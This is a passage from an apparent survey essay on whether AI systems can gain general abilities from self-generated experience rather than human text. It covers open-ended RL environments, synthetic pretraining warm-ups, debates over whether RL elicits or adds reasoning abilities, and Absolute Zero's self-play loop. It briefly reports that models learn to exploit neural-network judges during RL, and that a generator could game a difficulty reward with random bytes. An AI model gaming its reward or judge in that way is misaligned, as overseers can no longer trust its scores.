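In 2024 researchers at Oxford released Kinetix, a two-dimensional world of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. In every task, the agent must make the green shape touch the blue one without letting it touch a red one. Depending on the parts, this can mean driving a car, swinging an arm or landing a rocket. The researchers trained one agent on tens of millions of randomly generated tasks, selected with the p(1 − p) score. The agent could then solve some human-designed levels it had never practiced, but it did worse on larger and more complicated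 ones. Training it briefly on a specific level worked better than training a new agent from scratch, and solved some levels on which training from scratch failed completely.

In both XLand and Kinetix, practice on many tasks made related tasks easier to learn. Sutton told Patel he wasn't seeing this kind of transfer anywhere. But all four projects tested their agents in the same simulators used for training.

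### Which tasks are worth learning

The filter has a weakness that gets worse as the space of tasks grows. Suppose an agent reliably collects 16 stones but collects 17 only half the time. The filter gives collecting 17 the highest possible score, and once the agent has learned it, collecting 18 may take its place. A generator can produce challenges like this forever without leading the agent to anything new. In XLand and Kinetix, the designers limited this problem by choosing the ingredients of the tasks. A generator that could produce any task would need a way to tell interesting tasks from trivial variants.

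Difficulty alone is also a poor guide to which tasks are useful for training. Cowsik and colleagues use a generator that writes programs whose output a learner must predict. They first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but rejected this because it could earn the reward by mixing random bytes into an otherwise predictable sequence.

OMNI, which Clune and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a language model to pick which candidate tasks would be interesting for an agent to learn next, given a list of the tasks it can already do. It combines these choices with a measure of how fast the agent is improving at each task. In a simplified version of Minecraft full of repetitive and impossible tasks, agents trained this way learned more than agents whose tasks were chosen using the improvement measure alone. In a later version, OMNI-EPIC, the language model also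 writes the code for each new environment and its reward. The tasks can then be anything that can be programmed, but the judgement about which are worth learning comes from human text.

This is a significant concession for the experience route, because a sense of what is interesting seems to depend on knowing a lot about the world, and text is the easiest place to get that knowledge. The concession is only partial, because the reward that Cowsik and colleagues settled on, which depends on the learner's own recent progress, worked without any text. Programs that output the Fibonacci numbers first appeared by round 512, whereas sampling programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. A language model might have suggested Fibonacci numbers immediately, but the generator found them with no knowledge of mathematics. However, the researchers chose this reward after trying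 several others at small scale, and recognising structure in a short sequence of bytes is much easier than deciding what a household robot should practise.

Google DeepMind's more recent work starts from models trained on human data. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that plays 3D video games from the screen image. The agent is built on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and first learned from recordings of people playing. It can then practise in a game it has never seen. Gemini suggests tasks and scores the agent's attempts, and the agent trains on this experience without further human demonstrations.

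DeepMind has also tried SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3, a model from August 2025 that turns a written description into a 3D scene users can explore. The scenes stay consistent for a few minutes. Genie 3 comes close to the environment generator that Clune called for in 2019, but it learned what worlds look like from a large amount of recorded video.

SIMA 2 learned specific skills in new games through its own practice. It inherited its language, its basic controls, most of its ability to recognise what is on the screen, and its judgements about which tasks to attempt and whether it had succeeded. This is good evidence that a system first trained on human data can keep improving through tasks it sets itself, but it doesn't show whether a system could have reached the same point without that data.

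### Learning to predict patterns that nobody wrote

A second group of experiments trains networks, without an agent, to predict sequences from cellular automata, artificial grammars or random programs. The researchers then test whether this training helps on other tasks. Most of these experiments therefore test only one part of the experience route, the claim that general ability can develop without human data.

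In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) used the simplest cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is either on or off. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can be in eight combinations of states, and a rule assigns one of two outcomes to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on the output of each rule they selected. They then froze each network, attached new input and output layers, and trained only those layers on visual puzzles and on predicting the moves of strong chess players.

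Networks trained on complex rules learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves better than those trained on rules that soon settle into a uniform or repeating pattern. Some of the most chaotic rules also gave worse results, probably because they contained nothing the network could learn. The best data was structured but hard to predict, which fits the idea of epiplexity. Networks trained on complex rules also paid attention to earlier rows, although the latest row alone determines the next. They may have learned a more general way of using past information than the task required. However, the new layers learned chess from human games, and predicting a master's moves takes much less skill than playing at a master's level.

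*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses an old thought experiment to explain why random computation can be useful. A monkey typing at random on a typewriter has to get every letter of Shakespeare right by luck. A monkey at a computer only has to type a program that prints Shakespeare, which is shorter than the text itself because the text has structure. Random programs therefore produce output much richer in patterns than random letters.

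Bloem generated data by passing random characters through neural networks with random weights, then feeding the results through more such networks. He proved that repeating this brings the data closer to that of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, although the guarantee gets exponentially weaker with each step. A model trained only on this data predicted six simple kinds of sequence it had never seen better than chance. On some, it beat a standard method that predicts the next character by counting which ones have followed the last few, and larger models did better.

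Cowsik and colleagues' networks are the most ambitious of this kind because the generator adapts to the learner. The learner never trained on natural data, yet its predictions of web text, images, speech and music all improved steadily with more computation. It could also learn simple tasks from examples, such as adding numbers after about eight examples and reversing strings almost perfectly after enough of them. A learner trained on randomly sampled programs improved much more slowly and showed little sign of learning from examples.

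They fit the loss on each kind of data with the formula

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that the loss never goes below, A is a constant, and α says how quickly the loss approaches the floor. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about 25% of the gap between the loss and the floor. Earlier studies that trained on text itself found values from about 0.05 to 0.10. This sounds as if artificial data were just as good as text, but α only measures the rate of approach. The floor is higher for a model that has never seen any text, because no amount of computation on random programs will reveal that Paris is the capital of France.

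Cowsik and colleagues make this explicit by splitting what a model learns into two parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here N is the size of the network, and A, B and C are constants. D_c is the amount of what they call contingent information, the facts of a particular world or language. D_u is the amount of universal structure, such as copying, counting and nesting, which appears in many kinds of data. Self-play can shrink the last term but not the one before it. They assumed the formula rather than deriving it, and although it fits their results, real text may not divide so neatly. The formula still gives a reasonable account of what artificial data could replace. They say they don't see artificial data as a substitute for natural data.

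### How much text a warm-up saves

Most researchers in this area now train models briefly on artificial data before training them on text. This is a practical way to test whether a model learns universal structure from artificial patterns, because a model that does should then need less text to reach the same level of performance.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates, as a warm-up before the usual data. The models then needed only 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code and 86% of the usual mathematics to reach the same loss. In a separate test with very small networks, a warm-up on balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on retrieving an item from a long list. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the sequences, so it came from the structure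 of the data and not just from extra training.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* describes a richer source of patterns. Each training sequence shows a grid of 144 cells evolving under its own randomly chosen rule, which the model has to work out from the sequence. In the main experiments, a warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 6%, and models reached the baseline's final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. The gain on reasoning tests was smaller. On school mathematics problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

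*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* shows that such gains can be fragile. The researchers repeated one of the cellular automata experiments and found an improvement of 5.4%. They then changed the size of the random numbers used as the starting values of the model's token representations. This improved the model without a warm-up by 9%, more than the warm-up had, and left no distinguishable difference between the models with and without one. They did not retune the warm-up for the new setting, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from it.

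They also asked whether a developer with a fixed amount of computing should use any of it on artificial data. In their experiments it should not, even when the only text available was 100 million tokens, used repeatedly. When the computing used for the warm-up was not counted, the warm-up helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had gone by one billion. Children hear or read something like 100 million words growing up, so the benefit at that scale may matter to people who study language learning, though it matters little to developers who train on trillions of tokens.

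Yet *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in larger models. The main warm-up used sequences of interleaved brackets. After it, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 62.3 on ten tests with 63 billion tokens of text, compared with 62.0 after 84 billion tokens without the warm-up. The warm-up added about 1% more computation and reduced the text needed for a similar score by a quarter. A model with 7 billion parameters still gained 0.6 points on average.

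The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* mainly measures how well a model predicts text, while Yamaguchi and colleagues measure scores on tests. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) found that a warm-up task can raise test scores without improving text prediction. The task was to keep track of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. Models trained on it scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that need several steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. Scores on questions that only compare two separate facts did not improve consistently.

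But part of the disagreement remains. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* also found no consistent gain on tests when it held total computation fixed, and it criticises Yamaguchi and colleagues for using only one way of setting the initial weights. Most of their comparisons also rest on a single run. Settling the matter would require repeating the larger experiments with a better-tuned baseline.

The warm-up seems to teach quite specific skills. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on brackets made models better at finding a particular item earlier in a long passage, which is also what matching a closing bracket to its partner requires. They found no consistent improvement in grammar, which earlier researchers had expected from brackets. A warm-up on removing duplicates, which had worked for Jiang and colleagues, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Shinnick and colleagues found that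 replacing the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, left models worse at the multi-step questions than no warm-up. Such small changes should not matter this much if artificial data taught general reasoning.

Results also vary with the language. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) describes training models on brackets before English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, the study reproduced the original gain but found that it did not hold consistently across languages, model sizes and ways of dividing text into tokens.

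Researchers disagree about when to use the artificial data. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, models quickly lost their skill at the artificial task once text training began, and mixing the artificial data with the text throughout training prevented this. Shinnick and colleagues found that mixing was far less effective for multi-step questions than using the artificial data first. Both findings could be right if the lasting benefit is in how the network later learns from text rather than in the skill itself.

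None of this work has replaced text as the main source of a language model's knowledge. The cellular automata researchers hope eventually to pretrain a model entirely on artificial data and then have it learn meaning from a small, carefully chosen collection of text, but so far they have tested artificial data only as a warm-up. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed web text and trained on code and mathematics alone, the benefit of their warm-up almost vanished. At least in that experiment, artificial data made ordinary text more useful but could not substitute for it.

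### How far breadth has come without human data

Two kinds of system have achieved breadth without human data, but each is limited, and nobody has yet combined them. Agents such as AdA can explore an unfamiliar task and act on what they find, but only in worlds built from familiar parts. Cowsik and colleagues' learner can pick up patterns in anything from speech to source code, but it only predicts the next byte. A general system would need both that learner's range and AdA's ability to act.

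The failures so far are weak evidence that this is impossible, because the experiments have been small. Cowsik and colleagues' networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model, and text models of that size were not impressive either. But developers had good reason to scale up text models, because each larger one had new uses. An agent that excels at XLand has almost no uses outside it, so its developers have to fund a long period of progress before anyone benefits.

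People are also involved in all of these systems. DeepMind's researchers decided what objects and goals XLand contains, and the Kinetix team decided what counts as success. These choices contain much less information than a library of text, but they limit what an agent can learn. Cowsik and colleagues removed most of these limits by allowing any program, but nearly all programs are worthless.

Even with an ideal generator, an agent would still have to learn the facts and conventions of the human world from people, text or direct experience. The best hope for the experience route is that, after broad practice, an agent could learn a language or a profession from a small fraction of the data that models need now. The warm-up experiments have come closest to measuring this. The largest saving Jiang and colleagues report is a little under half of the text, in models of at most 1.3 billion parameters,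 but replacing the text route would take perhaps a thousandfold reduction.

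## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a language model or draws out existing ones

Pachocki's elicitation thesis holds that RL only draws out abilities that a language model already gained from pretraining on text, which would make text their source. If RL adds abilities, the model also gains some from its own experience of solving problems.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that no amount of later training can elicit an ability a language model never acquired in pretraining, which is the strongest form of the view that later training draws out existing abilities. It reports that fine-tuning on only 1,000 worked examples brought a model level with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. This result suggests that a little training can draw out a lot of ability, but it doesn't show what much more practice would do.

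### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

People who think RL does more than this often cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. DeepSeek took its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and went straight to RL, because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Each training step went roughly like this:

1. The program picks 32 questions, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, whose answers it can check automatically.
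2. The model writes 16 responses to each question. A response could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in the run up to 65,536.
3. A response earns a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right tags.
4. GRPO compares the 16 responses to each question and updates the weights.

DeepSeek's training run had 10,400 steps, during which the model generated about 5.3 million responses. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale reinforcement learning.

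The main test was the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. The model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human contestants, and a vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, though the training did not directly reward any of these changes.

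But R1-Zero relied heavily on human text. Its base model had learned from about 15 trillion tokens, and people wrote the practice problems. The starting accuracy of 15.6% also helped. When a model solves a problem that often, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds about 93% of the time, which gives GRPO a success to reinforce. By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on RL, describes a task so far beyond the base model that every attempt failed and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

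Some of the self-checking wasn't new either. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Chen and colleagues, found that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "aha" passages before any RL. When DeepSeek built R1, the version meant for general use, it went back to fine-tuning on thousands of examples before RL, partly because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

### Counting problems solved in many attempts

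The jump in accuracy leaves open whether the base model could already solve the same problems once in a while. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ at each attempt, then

pass@k = average over all problems of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, while a tuned model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

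| Attempts (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 60% |

In this example, training made the model reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. On a single attempt, the tuned model is 30 times as likely as the base model to answer correctly, but the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts. The base model is therefore the better choice for someone who can run 256 attempts and easily check the answers.

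Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models beat their starting models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning when each had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts grew, the starting models caught up and passed them. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about nine points on one benchmark. The base models could also plausibly have written the solutions that the RL-trained models produced. By contrast, distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's solutions, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

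Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. They don't claim that this limit is inherent to the method, and they call for more training, better exploration and longer interaction with environments.

A smaller test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short RL runs mostly taught models to format their answers properly. But longer training did more than this, as another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even after allowing for formatting.

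Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To address this, Yue and colleagues also tested coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, and read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge.

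That is reassuring, but the AIME sample is tiny, and one sound solution doesn't mean the other successes were sound. Wen, Liu and colleagues, also in 2025, counted an attempt only if an AI judge accepted the reasoning as well as the answer. By that measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME even at k = 1,024. This weakens the case that RL only draws out existing abilities in mathematics, but it doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on the judge.

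### Problems the base model never solves

Other researchers responded to Yue and colleagues by training for longer or on more unusual tasks. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems. The trained model nearly always solved some logic puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest, but on some mathematics tests the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems than the starting model could. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the experiment didn't test what RL can add to a plain base model.

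Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used a cleaner task. They invented a programming language and new puzzles for Manufactoria, an old game about building factories that sort robots, so no model could have seen the language or the puzzles in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none in 128 attempts per puzzle, and ordinary pass/fail RL made no progress.

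The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This helped at first, but complete solutions stayed extremely rare. When they switched back to pass/fail rewards, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then suddenly found the key strategy and reached nearly 100%.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that RL only makes known solutions more frequent. Still, 128 failed attempts at each of 100 puzzles show only that the average chance of success per attempt was probably below about one in 4,000. The partial credit also helped the model reach solutions it couldn't reach alone, much as feedback after each step did in the earlier 20-step example. Someone had to write the test cases, which is easy for programs but not for most other work.

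### How much the base model decides

Several experiments show that the same RL can have very different effects on different base models. In one, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded answers at random. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2, two other families of models, gained little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the result and the dispute that followed.

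A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so whatever improved must have been in the model already. Researchers disagree about how it got out:

- *Spurious Rewards* blames the limit on how far one update can move the policy. If an update can raise a token's probability by at most a fifth, a token at 0.5 can gain 0.1 but a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. On this account, random updates favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to work well for Qwen.
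- Others blame memorised test questions. Given the first 60% of a question from the test, Qwen could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its own practice problems don't appear among Qwen's listed training sources, and it attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to how varied the model's responses are.

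*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removes the problems as well, replacing each question with random tokens and rewarding responses by coin toss. When the instruction to solve a mathematics problem was kept, this training raised an OLMo-2 model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training contained no mathematics to learn from, so the gain was purely elicitation. This result doesn't rule out that correct rewards add abilities, but a higher score after RL is poor evidence of a new ability unless the researchers also tried random rewards.

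*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, by Gandhi and colleagues (2025), examines which reasoning habits help a model improve through RL. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, a small Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy after RL, while a Llama model of the same size reached about 30% after the same training. Before RL, Qwen already tended to check its work, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards from the target, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits before RL, it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama had lacked the habits rather than factual knowledge.

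For *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Meterez and colleagues pretrained their models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had read. The data included three collections of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. Within the first pass through the practice problems, RL led a model to use just one of these formats, while its accuracy rose sharply. By the end of RL, pass@64 had fallen slightly.

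RL usually settled on the format that had worked best for the base model, even when another was more common. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled one collection in the pretraining data, RL settled on that collection's format although it was less accurate, and the final model was worse.

### Experiments that control the pretraining data

*Echo Chamber* used real mathematical text, which makes it hard to say what counts as a new skill. Later experiments used artificial environments instead, where researchers can check every step.

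*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* uses word problems written by a program. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and the story can change from a zoo to a school while the arithmetic stays the same. The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems that take two to ten operations, then applied GRPO. They counted a solution only if every step was correct, so that lucky guesses at the answer would not count.

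On problems as hard as those in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points, and the improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations. RL on problems that were much too hard did not have this effect. Both sides could therefore be right about the tasks they studied, since mathematics benchmarks, unlike invented puzzles, resemble what models have read.

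The same experiment measured how much exposure to a new kind of story a model needed in pretraining. When such stories made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL could not teach the model to solve problems set in them. When they made up 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining problems set in these stories were all of the simplest kind, with two operations. This suggests using text to give the model a little of everything and RL to build on it. The researchers also tried spending part of the RL budget on next-token prediction with problems of intermediate difficulty, which did better than RL alone, by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

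However, none of these pretraining problems came from people. The experiment supports training a model on prediction and then on reward, but it provides little evidence about whether the data has to be human-written.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from Lichess, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied RL to chess puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves, the better it played after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 with little RL and 0.99 with a lot. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

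This is good evidence for the claim behind the text route that better prediction helps later. It is also consistent with an important part of the case for self-generated problem solving, because the best share of computation to use for RL grew with total computation, from 5% to 32% for the smallest model that Shen and colleagues studied in this way. They didn't include a model that learned chess from scratch, an approach that AlphaZero shows can work very well with look-ahead search.

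They also looked at how RL changed the probabilities of individual moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. For the larger models, pass@16 barely changed. Pass@k can therefore stay flat even when RL makes real discoveries, because losses elsewhere cancel them out. This is a reason for caution about the averages that Yue and colleagues report.

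### Building new procedures from old steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the clearest picture of how RL could go beyond the base model. Their task is to shorten a string of letters to a single target letter using fixed rules. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They pretrained a model from scratch on single steps like these, in no particular direction. They then used RL to reward it for reaching the target within 256 tokens.

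On the harder problems, the solution is too long to fit if the model writes every step, so it has to take shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one move, which it had never seen in pretraining. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model solved some problems at these levels in 16 attempts. During RL, it first got better at single steps, then started to merge them, and by the end mostly reused shortcuts it had found earlier.

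Pretraining still mattered a lot. Shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining data contained runs of several consecutive shortening steps. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of shortening steps the same but scattered them, RL did much worse. So RL could produce a strategy that the base model lacked, but the pretraining data had to include the strategy's parts in a useful order.

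They repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, using the task of simplifying logic circuits. The model first learned single steps from examples. RL then enabled it to solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. Before RL, it had rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. It also used one kind of shortcut after RL that its practice had never required.

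This is real evidence that RL can build something new, but the length limit makes the result look more dramatic than it is. With more room to write, the base model might have solved many of the same problems step by step. RL added a compressed way of doing something the model could already partly do. That is a significant gain, similar to a mathematician learning to use a theorem instead of proving it each time.

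Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a less hopeful result in *Select and Improve*. They taught a small Qwen model arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation, using some problems that required finding the result and others that required finding an unknown starting number. One version was trained only on solutions that worked forwards, another only on solutions that worked backwards, and a third on both. All three scored about 80% before RL. After RL on longer problems, the first two levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and neither discovered the method it was missing. The third passed 95% because it had learned which method suits which problem.

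The two studies' results may differ because of the length of training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL for 500 to 1,000 training steps, whereas the shortcuts in the letter task began to spread only after about 5,000. Merging two steps may also be easier than inventing the idea of working backwards.

Tests of other combinations show that the gains can be narrow. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that practised two mathematical skills separately did well on each, but usually failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution. Sun and colleagues found that their models handled harder and recombined tasks, but likewise struggled with those that needed an unusual idea.

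Practice on combinations helps with the first of these difficulties. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary RL. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practising the skills separately may not be enough for combining them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that RL on Countdown carried over to larger sets of numbers and to new arrangements of operations.

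### Practice compared with imitation

If a model learns something from experience that it doesn't learn from examples, RL should also transfer better than imitation. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), is the best-known evidence that it does. In one task, a model had to make 24 from four playing cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task with changed directions, RL raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation lowered it to 1.3%.

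The drop in performance after imitation is more striking than the gain from RL, but it may be due more to the examples than to imitation itself. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, also from 2025, revisits the card game and argues that the fine-tuned models had seen only one form of instructions and had learned to ignore them. With more varied instructions and step-by-step solutions, imitation matched or beat RL. Chu and colleagues also found that they had to fine-tune their model on examples before RL would work, because the model didn't follow instructions well enough to earn rewards.

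The letter task offers a fairer comparison, because both methods used the model's own attempts at the same problems. Imitation kept the successful attempts and trained the model to reproduce them. It improved faster at first, then stalled, while RL kept going. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how GRPO treats some feature of a solution, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and the feature occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO then makes the feature more or less likely according to the sign of

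k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and nine of the failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.75, or −0.25, so RL makes it rarer. Imitation trains the model only on the four successes, so it copies the shortcut from half of them. RL does better here because it also learns from failures, which a collection of good examples leaves out. Human text contains many mistakes, but they are rarely labeled as clearly.

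Imitation has its own advantage when the teacher knows more than the learner, because a stronger model's solutions can contain ideas that the learner would almost never try. Yue and colleagues' result on distillation shows this advantage.

### Using rewards during pretraining

All of this work keeps pretraining and RL separate, but several groups have tried to combine them so that a model learns to reason while it learns from text. Dong and colleagues tested their all-or-nothing reward for predicting the next token on a model with 14 billion parameters, using a few thousand competition problems with their solutions. Accuracy on the tokens hardest to predict rose from about 20% to 24%. The starting model was already a reasoning model, so the experiment applied RL to the pretraining task but not during the pretraining stage.

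*RLP*, from Nvidia, uses a reward that is less all-or-nothing:

r = log p(next token | text, reasoning) − log p(next token | text)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the true next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The model gets a reward at each position it practises on, and any text will do, so the method avoids both the shortage of checkable problems and the long wait for a single pass/fail result. A 12-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of tests rose from 43% to 61%. The model had already been trained on nearly 20 trillion tokens, and the new stage used only about 250 million. The gain is large for so little data, but some of it could come from drawing out existing abilities, as happens with random rewards.

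Other attempts work between the usual stages. *ExpRL* (2026) applies RL in mid-training, the stage between general pretraining and the final practice on problems. Its later runs each used a single machine with eight processors. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixes RL with next-token prediction in the same updates. Adding some ordinary pretraining text helped the model stay good at predicting text but usually made it worse at reasoning. So the two kinds of training can push the weights in different directions even when they run together.

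In a 2025 position paper, *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues propose that a model learn reasoning from scratch through RL, on artificial tasks of increasing difficulty, and get its knowledge separately. Their evidence includes language models' trouble with simple tasks in obscure programming languages, which suggests that the models' reasoning is tied to familiar material. They argue for the plan but don't carry it out for a general language model. Shen and colleagues consider starting without any pretraining impractical for now because, as Patel also argues, rewards would be far too rare.

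## Language models that set their own problems

In most RL experiments on language models so far, people chose the practice problems or wrote the program that generated them. A model that set its own problems would be closer to what supporters of the experience route have in mind. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known attempt, in which a single model learns both by writing small programming puzzles and by solving them.

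### How Absolute Zero works

Each puzzle consists of a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing. Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list. For the input [3, 4, 7, 2] its output is 20, which allows three kinds of task:

- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that would produce it. The list [2, 4] is also correct here, because it gives 20 too.
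- Induction: given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. The solver sees only half of the examples, and its program must work on the others as well, so it can't just list the answers it was shown.

Training repeats a loop:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a different one. For an induction task, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
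2. A Python interpreter runs the program. It rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package, or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The same model tries to solve the puzzle.
4. The interpreter checks the answer.
5. An RL update changes the weights using the rewards for both proposing and solving.

The only puzzle that Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. The aim of training is to maximise

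J(θ) = E[ r_propose(τ, π_θ) + λ · E[ r_solve(y, y\*) ] ]

where τ is the proposed task, π_θ is the model with weights θ, y is its answer, y\* is the correct answer, and λ sets how much solving counts relative to proposing. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. In practice, a wrong answer scores −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of attempts at the task that succeed:

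r_propose = 1 − r̄ if r̄ is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r̄ is exactly 0 or 1

If the model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, r̄ is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. With seven successes the reward would be 0.125, and with eight or none it would be zero.

With eight attempts per task, the proposer's average reward is highest for tasks that the model solves about a quarter of the time. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the average reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, which peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26. It falls to 0.50 when p = 0.5. It is only 0.29 when p = 0.05, because tasks that hard often produce no successes and therefore no reward.

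### Results against human-set problems

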